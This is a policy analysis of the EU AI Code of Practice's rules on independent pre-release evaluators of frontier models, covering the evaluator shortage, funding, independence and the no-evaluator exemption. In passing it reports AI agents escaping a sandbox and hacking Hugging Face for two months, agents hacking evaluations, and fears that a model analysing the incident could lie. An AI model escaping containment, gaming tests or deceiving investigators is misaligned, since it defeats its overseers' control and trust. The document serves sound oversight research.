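Two other American non-profits are close to joining the list. Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident with METR, but that investigation was not a pre-release model test. Transluce has begun work on OpenAI's alignment tests and has announced a mental health evaluation. Including both would bring the total to 11, eight of them in the United States.

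### Harmful manipulation and CBRN

Harmful manipulation has the least coverage, since no developer in these disclosures names an outside tester for it. Google probably comes closest. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of the four main risks in the company's safety framework, and Google's unnamed outside testers may have touched on it under "societal risk". Transluce's evaluation may also overlap, but it concerns harm to an individual user's mental health, which is a different problem from manipulation as the Code defines it.

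Researchers outside the companies study how persuasive AI models are, but a signatory needs someone to assess its particular model before release and judge whether that model makes large-scale manipulation materially easier. A study published six months after release can help only with later models.

This gap might be the easiest to fill. In a basic experiment, researchers recruit several hundred people, have some of them talk to the model, and compare how their views change with how a control group's views change. Psychologists and political scientists already run similar experiments, which do not require classified information. It is harder to judge what the result implies for an election or a financial market, where a small effect on each person could matter if the model reached millions of people. The field has few agreed methods for this, so an evaluator might meet the Code's conditions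 and still produce a result that is hard to interpret.

The table lists five organisations for CBRN, but only UK AISI and CAISI are listed as testing chemical capabilities. SecureBio covers only biology, and FAR.AI and Gray Swan tested whether they could get past safeguards, not how much the model knows. The list of testers for GPT-5 includes nobody for radiological or nuclear risks.

Secrecy makes the lack of testers for nuclear risks harder to fix than the lack of testers for manipulation. A private evaluator can check whether a model knows what is in published textbooks, but to judge whether an answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, the evaluator has to know which steps are difficult and which information is missing from public sources. Governments classify much of that knowledge. An outside organisation without cleared staff could therefore overestimate the danger of an answer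 that sounds impressive, or overlook a dangerous one that sounds dull. The same applies to chemical weapons, probably to a lesser extent.

It is unclear how much CBRN testing the AI Office will require. The Code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one specified risk. If the office accepts a good biological test as covering most of that risk, SecureBio and perhaps a few other biosecurity groups can do the work. If it wants evidence for each kind of weapon, signatories will depend almost entirely on government bodies or contractors with security clearance. CBRN would therefore be harder to cover fully than manipulation, although manipulation has the fewest testers today.

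### How much depends on a few organisations

Only a few evaluators appear with more than one company. UK AISI has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and METR's work covers those three and Meta. Apollo has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had already noted additional testing by METR and Apollo in its July 2025 comparison of the companies' dangerous-capability evaluations. CAISI probably belongs in this group too, since Transformer mentions it among the bodies to which OpenAI and other companies give access before release. The other five appear with one company each, although some may have done undisclosed work.

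METR is an example of how short-staffed the field is. Business Standard, citing Business Insider, put its staff at about 35 in 2026. Six of them are working inside Anthropic. Sending a team of that size to each of ten providers would take 60 people, about 1.7 times METR's entire staff.

If METR and Apollo both turned down new work, UK AISI and Andon Labs would be the only evaluators left in the table for loss of control. A company cannot hire UK AISI on demand because it is a government institute, and Andon Labs is small. A signatory preparing a release would then have to find an evaluator with no public record of testing frontier models, postpone the release, or claim that no qualified evaluator was available.

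If an evaluator lost its independence, the effects would be narrower at first, because the Code defines independence in relation to a particular signatory. If the AI Office decided that Apollo had become too dependent on OpenAI's money, OpenAI would need another evaluator, but Anthropic could keep using Apollo. It would be more damaging if an evaluator were found to have softened a report to keep a client. Every company that had relied on that evaluator would have weaker evidence, and the AI Office might question several Model Reports at once.

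Because the field is small, companies also share blind spots. An error in a test that METR runs on four companies' models will affect all four results, and there may be nobody else with a comparable test who could notice it. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies to let their evaluators report where their conclusions differ. This is possible today for loss of control, at least for the largest companies. For chemical weapons there are two government bodies to compare, and for manipulation there are no named testers.

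The Code's conditions do not require an evaluator to be in the EU, so the concentration in the United States and United Kingdom is legally allowed. But it means the AI Office relies on organisations over which it has little influence. The US or UK government could remove the only named testers for chemical risks by changing what CAISI or UK AISI does. Governments cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members, including the EU and France (Christoph, 2026, *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*). But only the British and American institutes appear as testers in the disclosures described above.

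### Could universities and security firms qualify?

Arguably, more organisations could do this work than the nine in the table. Appendix 3.5 applies to one risk at a time, and each of the seven private organisations appears under only one risk, while the two government institutes cover more than one. A specialist can therefore enter the field without building a large organisation.

This argument probably works best for cyber offence. Security firms have long been paid to attack their clients' systems, and they already handle confidential information. They would need to learn how to get the best performance out of a model and how to measure it, but Irregular, a security specialist, does this well enough that OpenAI has used it repeatedly. For biology, universities and public health laboratories have the necessary scientists. Academics at Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and Uppsala signed the AI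 Evaluator Forum's letter, though they did so in a personal capacity and many work on policy rather than testing.

New evaluators will probably start with automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects newcomers to begin there, so its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) recommends practices for such tests. Automated tests are relatively cheap to repeat and can be applied consistently to different models. But they have limitations, and for a flagship model a signatory would probably also need hands-on testing by experts or a study with human participants.

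Availability may be a greater obstacle for universities than expertise. A research group plans its work around grants, teaching and doctoral projects, and would struggle to free up a week at short notice when a company has a model ready. Some groups also receive funding from AI companies, which again raises the question of their independence. Security firms are used to short deadlines, but many sell other services to the same companies. That would conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's proposed standard, though not necessarily with the Code's.

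This wider pool helps least with the risk of loss of control. Few university departments or security firms have studied whether a model is hiding its abilities or working against its developers, and the newer forms of testing require detailed knowledge of how companies train their models. People usually gain that knowledge at an AI company or at one of the organisations already in the table.

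## Why is the supply of evaluators slow to grow?

The shortage of experienced people probably holds the field back most. Money was scarce until recently, but at least one leading evaluator now has more funding than it can quickly use to hire staff. Evaluators also have to replace tests that have become too easy for newer models, put a lot of labour into each investigation, and sometimes meet security requirements that a small organisation cannot afford. AI companies decide how much outsiders get to see, and critics blame them for part of the shortage.

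### Experienced people are hard to hire

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Business Insider in summer 2026 that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised substantial funding, according to Business Standard. She would ideally make METR many times larger, according to a Chinese account of the same interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Companies, government bodies and religious groups had asked METR for help, and she said there was far more work than it could cover.

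METR pays well, and describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI labs. Its *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), an advertisement for a research post in Berkeley, offered between $285,548 and $503,116 a year. Another advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offered $250,000 to $450,000, with the possibility of much more for exceptional researchers.

That may be true of base salaries, but AI companies often give staff shares as well, which a non-profit can't do. The difference in total pay is hard to estimate. A start-up founder quoted in *Ai hiring frenzy startup challenges* said that a friend who had dropped out of high school could earn about $2 million a year at OpenAI. That is four times the top of METR's advertised range, but it is a single anecdote from someone complaining about how hard it is to recruit.

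METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, gives a more positive account of its hiring. It credits "strong interest from candidates" and donors' support for several new hires, including researchers from top PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. Both accounts could be right if many people apply but few could already lead an investigation inside an AI company. METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, according to CNBC.

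Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, CNBC reports. So an evaluation business can grow quickly, but this growth adds little to the supply of people who can test for the Code's four specified risks, because Vals AI builds benchmarks of how well models do industry-specific tasks.

Hiring does not always enlarge the field. If METR recruits someone from Redwood Research or UK AISI, the total number of evaluators stays the same. New PhD graduates do add to the total, but the people who can train them are the same senior staff who run the evaluations. This is probably the main reason the field cannot grow as fast as its budgets.

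### Funding and independence

In late 2025, METR was still asking donors for money. It wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or roughly $15 million in total. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to CNBC, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024.

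The two figures are not quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. In October 2024, for example, METR announced about $17 million from a philanthropic initiative (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). This was more than the total contributions it reported for that year, so some of the money presumably counted towards later years. Even so, $71 million would pay about 140 researchers for a year at the top of METR's advertised pay range, not counting computing, offices and benefits. That is four times METR's staff of about 35 in the summer.

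Other evaluators may still be short of money. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August, but it has a product to pitch to investors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that money was the problem "to a degree", because nobody has settled who should pay evaluators or what their business model is. Donors are more likely to know METR than a university group or a new firm. Donors can also stop giving, and their gifts do not automatically rise with the number of models that need testing.

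AI companies are the obvious customers, and the Code does not appear to forbid them from paying. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes several ways such payments can influence evaluators. An evaluator may come to rely on regular contracts from one company. Staff who used to work at an AI company may still own shares in it, since they usually cannot sell them for some time. Others may hope to work there later. The paper cites research on financial auditing, where similar incentives shift findings in management's favour even without outright fraud. It also gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.

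AI evaluators may face more pressure than auditors to please their clients. Company law generally requires large firms to have an auditor, so a firm that dismisses a strict one has to hire another. Outside the EU's Code, an AI company can usually stop using evaluators. Venkatasubramanian imagined an evaluator wondering, after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

Anthropic has chosen to pay outside evaluators in at least one case. In September 2026, it announced that staff from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly because it was urgent, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model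 is safe* (2026) reports that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict of interest.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry. But it has disclosed that it depends on AI companies for access to non-public models and for some free computing power when it uses their products. It wrote that this gives it an incentive to keep relations with them "cordial". An evaluator that refuses fees therefore removes one conflict of interest but still needs the companies' cooperation. It also gives up income that could grow with demand. This has not held METR back in 2026, because donors have been generous, but it might if donations fell.

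### Tests wear out

METR's best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the time people need for software tasks that an AI model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR needs both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) describes how METR was running out of tasks that the strongest models fail. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took people 16 hours or longer, and the hardest took about 30 hours.

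The results became very uncertain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. A company or regulator could hardly use such a result to decide whether a new model was more dangerous than the last one.

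Longer tasks are expensive to make. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to do the tasks, to measure how long people take. By Lee's arithmetic, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Ten such tasks with three people on each would cost $240,000, which is still less than METR's lowest advertised research salary. Finding the programmers is harder. Lee doubted that METR could recruit enough experienced people for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs to take part.

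Collecting tasks of the right length is also not enough. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An evaluator that copied METR's method would need to check that its longer tasks were harder for models.

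METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, gives an update on models' ability to do AI research. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update came more than seven months after Lee's article, and METR already had staff who had built such a suite.

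A new evaluator may have to build its own test tasks. Existing evaluators have good reason to keep theirs private, because a model that has seen the answers in training will look more capable than it is. To run its tests, a new evaluator can use Hawk, METR's open-source platform for large-scale evaluations, which METR says at least one government unit uses.

Cheating by AI agents adds to evaluators' work. METR found that in some apparently successful runs of long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in another way. Evaluators therefore can't rely on the automatic score alone and have to check how the model reached it.

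This evidence comes mostly from software tasks, so it applies mainly to loss of control and cyber offence. Exam-style tests of biological knowledge may stop being useful for similar reasons. Studies that measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work probably stay useful for longer, but each one costs more.

### The labour behind each investigation

The Hugging Face inquiry described earlier had only three investigators to analyze the material from an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents had worked together. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators wrote that a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

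The investigators still produced a 91-page report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But OpenAI set the terms and limited the inquiry to the week of the attack, although the incident lasted two months, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. More investigators could have read more of that week's records, but they would have needed OpenAI's agreement to examine the rest of the incident.

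For METR's study of Anthropic, four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If they worked full time, this was 4 × 11 × 5 = 220 person-days, nearly three times the 80 person-days assumed earlier for a short assessment. The study's one main question was whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research enough to produce two years of progress in one.

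According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The range was this wide even after an experienced team spent a person-year on the work, with more access than METR had expected. Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much of the speed-up came from AI, so other evaluators can't fully check the work or learn from it.

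More incidents would mean more investigations. METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to investigate the most serious cases in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. If investigators spent as much time on site for ten of the 44 as they did for the Hugging Face inquiry, that would take 180 person-days, not counting analysis and report writing.

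### Can AI tools stretch a small staff?

The Hugging Face investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The errors already described were less worrying than the possibility that the model had lied in its analysis. The investigators said they had not noticed it lying, but were not confident that they would have. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks this will probably change.

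Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist and another of the investigators, said that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. That is a serious weakness, because investigators have to doubt the agents' account of events. Better models will probably miss fewer details, but they may also be better at deceiving the people who use them. Evaluators could reduce this risk by using another developer's model, but then they might have to send one company's confidential records to a competitor.

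METR's November update also gives little reason to hope that AI will replace scarce evaluators. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but the METR staff who scored them considered none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI is much better at work that a computer can check. METR found in early 2026 that agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to verify. Evaluators can therefore use agents to build test software, run tests and search through logs. Agents help much less with deciding what to test and whether to believe the result, which requires experience. AI companies also use them to speed up their own research, so evaluators may have more models and records to examine.

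### Secure facilities and clearances

For nuclear and chemical weapons, security requirements may be a harder limit than hiring. Evaluators need classified knowledge to judge some of a model's answers, and only a government can clear people to see it. Governments usually grant clearances to their own citizens and sometimes to those of close allies. Higher salaries would not get staff cleared any sooner. An evaluation organization would also need secure rooms and computers, probably before it had a paying client.

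Cyber testing often doesn't require clearances, but it needs a test environment that the model cannot escape. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's environment and hacked through other systems for two months before anyone realised. They also reached a cluster of computers inside OpenAI and exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet. An outside evaluator running similar tests on its own computers would face the same risk with far fewer security engineers. It could use the provider's computers instead, but would then depend on the provider for much of its evidence.

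Evaluators are also potential targets for hacking, since they may hold confidential information about several competing companies. One of the open-ended challenges METR has set for AI agents was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

### Do companies cause the shortage by limiting access?

Some critics think evaluators look scarce partly because AI companies give them little time and information. There is good evidence that companies do this. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. It reduced the scope of its work and received four days, according to NPR. The AEF-1 standard says independent evaluators often need at least 20 business days, and the Code gives the same figure as an example.

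SecureBio's case does not seem unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "can almost dictate terms".

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 also limit what evaluators can do. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed.

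Employees may be reluctant to help as well. OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the evidence his company redacted from METR's report was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. Anthropic would probably have shared less with METR if it had expected everything it shared to become public.

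Companies still restrict evaluators' access, but this does not seem to be the main limit, because METR is already short of people for the work the companies allow. Barnes described the shortage in the summer, before the companies promised outsiders employee-like access. Since then, METR has taken on the work inside Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier.

Longer access would also make the shortage more visible. If SecureBio had used 20 business days for Astra with the same team, the evaluation would have taken five times as much labour. An evaluator with a full schedule would have had to turn other work away. Companies that limit evaluators to a few days therefore make it look as though proper evaluations need fewer people than they do.

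Limited access probably reduces the supply of evaluators over several years. People learn to evaluate frontier models by working with models and records that the public cannot see, and newcomers without a track record will struggle to get access to them. SecureBio had four days with Astra, which probably left its experienced staff little time to train anyone new.

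## What happens when a provider finds no qualified evaluator?

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a signatory that cannot appoint a qualified outside evaluator may still release its model if it started looking early, promptly notified the evaluators it identified, and took the missing evidence into account when it judged whether the risk was acceptable. Signatories may need this exemption often, at least for harmful manipulation, because developers have named no outside tester for it.

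### The conditions

The exemption covers signatories that "fail to appoint" a qualified evaluator, according to the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. This wording would also cover a company that found three competent evaluators, negotiated with all of them and appointed none. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) paraphrases the condition as being unable to secure evaluators "after reasonable efforts". That phrase is not in the Code, but it is a sensible reading because it makes the exemption depend on how hard the company tried.

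The company must have made "early search efforts". The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as one example, so a company could instead write directly to every organisation known to test for the risk. This might work better than an advertisement in such a small field.

The Code does not define "early". A reasonable test would be whether an evaluator who replied on the last day of the call would still have time to do the work before release. A four-week call that closed two days before release would fail this test, although it would match the example.

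The exemption also requires "promptly notifying identified evaluators", but the Code does not specify what the company should tell them. It could be that work is available, or that the company has chosen them. Under either reading, a company cannot collect names and then wait until the launch is too close for anyone to accept. It would also struggle to claim the exemption if it had never contacted an evaluator it knew about.

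### How missing evidence counts against a model

A company that meets these conditions must still "take into account the potential additional uncertainty" from having no external evaluation. It must judge under Measure 4.1 of the Code whether the risk is acceptable, and may release the model only if it is.

Under that measure, a signatory defines measurable levels of capability, called tiers, for each specified risk and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its assessment, such as tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do. The margin should be wider if nobody outside the company has checked those tests.

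Suppose a company decides that its current safeguards are no longer enough once a model can complete 50 percent of a set of simulated cyberattacks. With outside testing, it might keep a margin of 10 percentage points and treat 40 percent as the limit. Without outside testing, it might widen the margin to 15 points and lower the limit to 35 percent. The company could release a model that scored 37 percent only if outsiders had tested it. Otherwise, Measure 4.2 would require it to take further steps, such as adding safeguards or restricting the release, and assess the risk again.

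These figures are invented, and the Code does not provide any. The signatory chooses the tiers, the margin and the amount to add for a missing evaluator, so it could add very little. The Code's recitals refer to the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. This is a reason not to add only a token amount, but it does not give the AI Office a number to enforce.

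The duty also makes no difference to a model far below the limit. In the example, a model that scored 12 percent would pass with either margin. The adjustment matters for models close to a dangerous level, where a second opinion is also most valuable.

### The justification in the Model Report

Under Measure 7.4, a signatory that used no independent external evaluator must justify this in its Model Report. If this was because it found no qualified evaluator, it must explain how it met the conditions above. A signatory that used at least one evaluator must instead explain its choice, based on the qualification criteria.

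The AI Office does not have to approve the Measure 7.4 justification before the release, and may not see it until afterward. A signatory normally submits its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the signatory provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must cover the safety margins and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision to proceed, but it does not have to include the justification. The AI Office could therefore learn at launch that no outside evaluator had tested a model, but not learn why until three weeks later.

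The public may never learn that a provider found no qualified evaluator. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the search for evaluators does not appear in the Code's description of that summary.

Under the Code, small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps, a somewhat larger class of company, can ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office "may provide support or resources" but has no duty to, and a small signatory can claim the exemption without asking first. These companies may also put less detail in their Model Reports if they lack capacity, so a small provider could search briefly and submit only a short justification. This seems a weak arrangement, because newcomers are also the least likely to have contacts with evaluators.

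### How the rule came about

The Act does not require outside testing. Recital 114, part of its introductory text, mentions adversarial testing "through internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The Code's drafts went further from the start. The first, published in November 2024, called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment, for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties, according to The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. The Decoder questioned who could do this work and whether the AI Office had the expertise.

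The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) was firmer. It would have required signatories to obtain independent external assessments of a model's systemic risks, including model evaluations, before placing it on the market, unless the model could be "deemed sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said this draft made it harder for providers to "self-exclude" from outside assessment than the previous one had.

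Tech industry bodies called the external assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, an industry blog post, argued that lawmakers had explicitly rejected mandatory external assessments while negotiating the Act, and that going beyond the Act would put signatories at a disadvantage to companies that did not sign.

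*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, states the objection most fully. It argued that expert assessors "are few", that the science of evaluation was young, and that no well-founded criteria existed for judging whether outside tests were valid. It proposed that the Code merely encourage external assessment before release, and only when three conditions held: the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the provider lacked the expertise to assess those risks itself, and it could find qualified assessors.

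Soder and Oueslati (2025) drew a different conclusion from the same shortage in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement from the think tank Interface. They wanted the Code to require third-party assessment by default, with exemptions "only if no qualified assessor can be found within a four-week search". They likened relying on internal tests alone to letting companies write and grade their own exams, and pointed out that EU law requires outside checks on products such as syringes and boilers. They also argued that a firm default would give new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market. They wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, and the EU and its member states to help fund them.

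Both proposals would have excused a provider from outside assessment if it could not find an assessor. The industry proposal would have let a provider rely on its own tests in any case, because outside assessment would have stayed optional even when all three conditions held. Interface's proposal would have allowed this only after the provider had searched for an assessor without success.

The requirement was contested until drafting ended. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* alleged that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access while they argued for a weaker text. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" (Kroet). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* (2025) reports that a streamlined draft in June kept third-party evaluators but set conditions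 for using internal teams. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that removing the requirement was discussed during drafting, but that the final version kept it.

The final text resembles Interface's proposal, since 20 business days is four weeks and outside testing is the default, but this does not prove that the drafters took the idea from Interface. The final rule is looser than the proposal because the four-week search is an example, not a requirement, and the company only has to fail to appoint an evaluator, which can happen even when it finds one. The rule is narrower than the third draft because outside evaluators now only have to run model evaluations, not assess the risk as a whole.

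### How long does a proper search take?

A 20-day call followed by 20 days of testing, the period the Code gives as an example, takes 40 business days, or eight weeks. The table assumes another ten days for the company to choose an evaluator, agree a contract and carry out security checks. Appendix 4.4 of the Code, for instance, provides for background checks on contractors who could gain access to a model's unreleased parameters. The table assumes five more days for reading the results and deciding on the release.

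| Step | Business days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Public call for evaluators | 20 | 20 |
| Choice of evaluator, contract and security checks (assumed) | 10 | 30 |
| Testing | 20 | 50 |
| Reading the results and deciding on the risk (assumed) | 5 | 55 |

The whole process takes 55 business days, or 11 weeks. Contracts could easily take longer, especially if the evaluator needs deep access to the model or the two sides disagree about publication.

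Leading companies release major models a few months apart. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with at least GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between, so the average gap was no more than about 19 weeks. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 roughly four months apart, with other models in between. An 11-week process would fit into these gaps but take up more than half of each. A company that released a flagship every 13 weeks would have two weeks to spare.

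Evaluators need a nearly finished model only for testing, so a company could publish its call and sign a contract while it was still training the model. Only testing and reading the results, which would take about five weeks, could then delay a release. A provider that plans ahead therefore has little reason to claim it had no time to search. The testing period is harder to fit in, as the short access that outsiders had to GPT-5 and Astra suggests.

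The time limits also create a bad incentive. If nobody answers the call, the company can proceed after 20 business days, subject to its own risk assessment, whereas the process takes 55 business days if a suitable evaluator answers. A company that starts its search only when the model is nearly ready therefore saves seven weeks if the search fails.

### Three test cases

In the easiest case, a company publishes a call for evaluators of harmful manipulation, leaves it open for 20 business days, and receives no applications. The company has done what the example describes and has nobody to notify. It can claim the exemption, but it must account for the added uncertainty and justify its claim in the Model Report.

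The AI Office might still ask whether anyone saw the call. A company that knew of suitable psychologists but waited for them to notice a page on its website would have a weaker case than one that wrote to them. The terms of the call matter too. An evaluator may ignore an offer of five days' access because it cannot do the work in that time.

The Code also does not state explicitly how long a failed search remains valid. The exemption applies to a full risk assessment, and signatories usually have to carry out another within six months for their most capable models. They can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, but a company that had no external test has none to reuse, so it should have to search again.

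It is harder to decide whether the exemption applies when a company finds a qualified evaluator but cannot agree with it on pay or on who controls publication. Under a literal reading of the Code, the company has failed to appoint an evaluator and can claim the exemption. But other parts of the Code limit the terms it can reasonably insist on. The evaluator must be free from the company's control in reaching its conclusions, and Measure 7.4 refers to external evaluators keeping control over the publication of their findings. Demanding a veto over the report would conflict with both provisions, so it would be strange if a company could claim the exemption because an evaluator refused that demand.

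An evaluator that needs confidential information, however, must agree to protect it to count as adequately qualified. If the evaluator refuses, the company can say that it found no qualified evaluator. Many disputes will probably be less clear, because a company can describe an embarrassing finding as commercially confidential. The text does not specify who decides these disputes.

The Code requires signatories to give evaluators adequate time, computing power and engineering support, but it does not mention a fair fee. If an evaluator asked for €400,000 and the provider offered €100,000, the AI Office would have to judge whether the offer was serious. It could compare the offer with what the provider had paid other evaluators, or with the cost of running the same test internally.

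In the third case, a company appoints an evaluator qualified to test for cyber offence but not for biological risk. Since Appendix 3.5 applies to each risk separately, the company still has to look for someone to test for biological risk. If it finds no one, the exemption covers only biological risk, and the company should account for the added uncertainty in its assessment of that risk.

However, Measure 7.4 does not match this rule, because it requires a justification only if no external evaluator took part. Once the company has a cyber evaluator, the literal text obliges it to explain why it chose that evaluator, but not why no external evaluator tested for biological risk. The AI Office could probably still identify the gap from the rest of the Model Report, which must describe the evaluations and the resources that external evaluators received. It could also ask for an explanation. The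 Code's recitals require it to be interpreted in line with the aim of assessing and reducing risk, and a careful signatory would explain each missing evaluator without being asked.

This mismatch may be the most important gap in the rule. The largest providers already work with outside testers for some risks, so few of them will have no evaluator at all. They will instead lack evaluators for particular risks, where the duty to justify is weakest.

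### Does the exemption protect a young market or discourage searching?

The case for the exemption is strong for some risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls the third-party ecosystem for frontier models "relatively nascent". Without the exemption, a provider that found no qualified evaluator for manipulation would have to postpone its model indefinitely, hire someone unqualified, or leave the Code. Because the Code is voluntary, a rule that signatories could not meet would probably drive some of them out, and the AI Office would lose their other commitments too. The few existing evaluators could also delay any release by being too busy to test the model.

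The exemption is most likely to apply where outside evidence is most useful. The Frontier Model Forum notes that third-party assessment may be particularly helpful in specialised or classified areas, where providers may lack the data or expertise. Nuclear and chemical weapons are examples, and private evaluators are scarce in both.

Critics could also argue that the exemption rewards a half-hearted search. The company writes the call for applicants, judges them, decides the terms and sets the safety margin if the search fails. Cost is probably not its main reason for avoiding outsiders, since Soder and Oueslati described assessments as a minimal expense for the big companies, which spend millions or even billions on training. These companies care more about avoiding delay and protecting secrets, and a failed search achieves both.

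Easy exemptions could also keep the field small. A group of biologists deciding whether to start an evaluation business would want to know that providers will need them. If providers can easily claim that no suitable evaluator exists, the group may not start, which would make the same claim more convincing the next year. Soder and Oueslati's argument about certainty for new evaluators depends on the exemption being hard to get.

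Both readings are plausible, and which fits better depends on the risk and the company. A signatory that cannot find a manipulation evaluator deserves the benefit of the doubt for now. OpenAI or Anthropic would struggle more to explain a failed search for a cyber or loss-of-control evaluator, because each has repeatedly worked with outsiders on these risks. A newcomer that reported the same failure would be more believable, particularly if the established evaluators were busy with its larger competitors.

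### Has any provider relied on it?

It is unclear whether any signatory has used the exemption, because signatories send their justification to the AI Office and can leave it out of the published summary. If any has, it was most likely for manipulation, but the lack of a named tester for that risk has several possible explanations. The company may have used testers without naming them, as Google and xAI have done for other risks. It may have treated the model as similarly safe, searched for testers and failed to find any, or not followed the Code on this point. Only the AI Office can determine which explanation is correct, if it has asked the company.

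### What could the AI Office do about a doubtful search?

The AI Office could start by asking for evidence of the search. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and provide this information on request. Useful evidence would be the text and date of the call, the organisations contacted, their replies, and the terms the company offered. The Code does not list these items, and it lets signatories wait until the AI Office asks before compiling such information. A sensible company would save its correspondence anyway, because otherwise it would have little to show.

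The AI Office could also check the company's account by asking evaluators whether the company had approached them and what it had offered. The office already knows many of them through its workshops and network. Because the field is so small, this would probably reveal a sham search quickly. Some evaluators might hesitate to contradict a company they depend on for access, so the office would have to keep their answers confidential.

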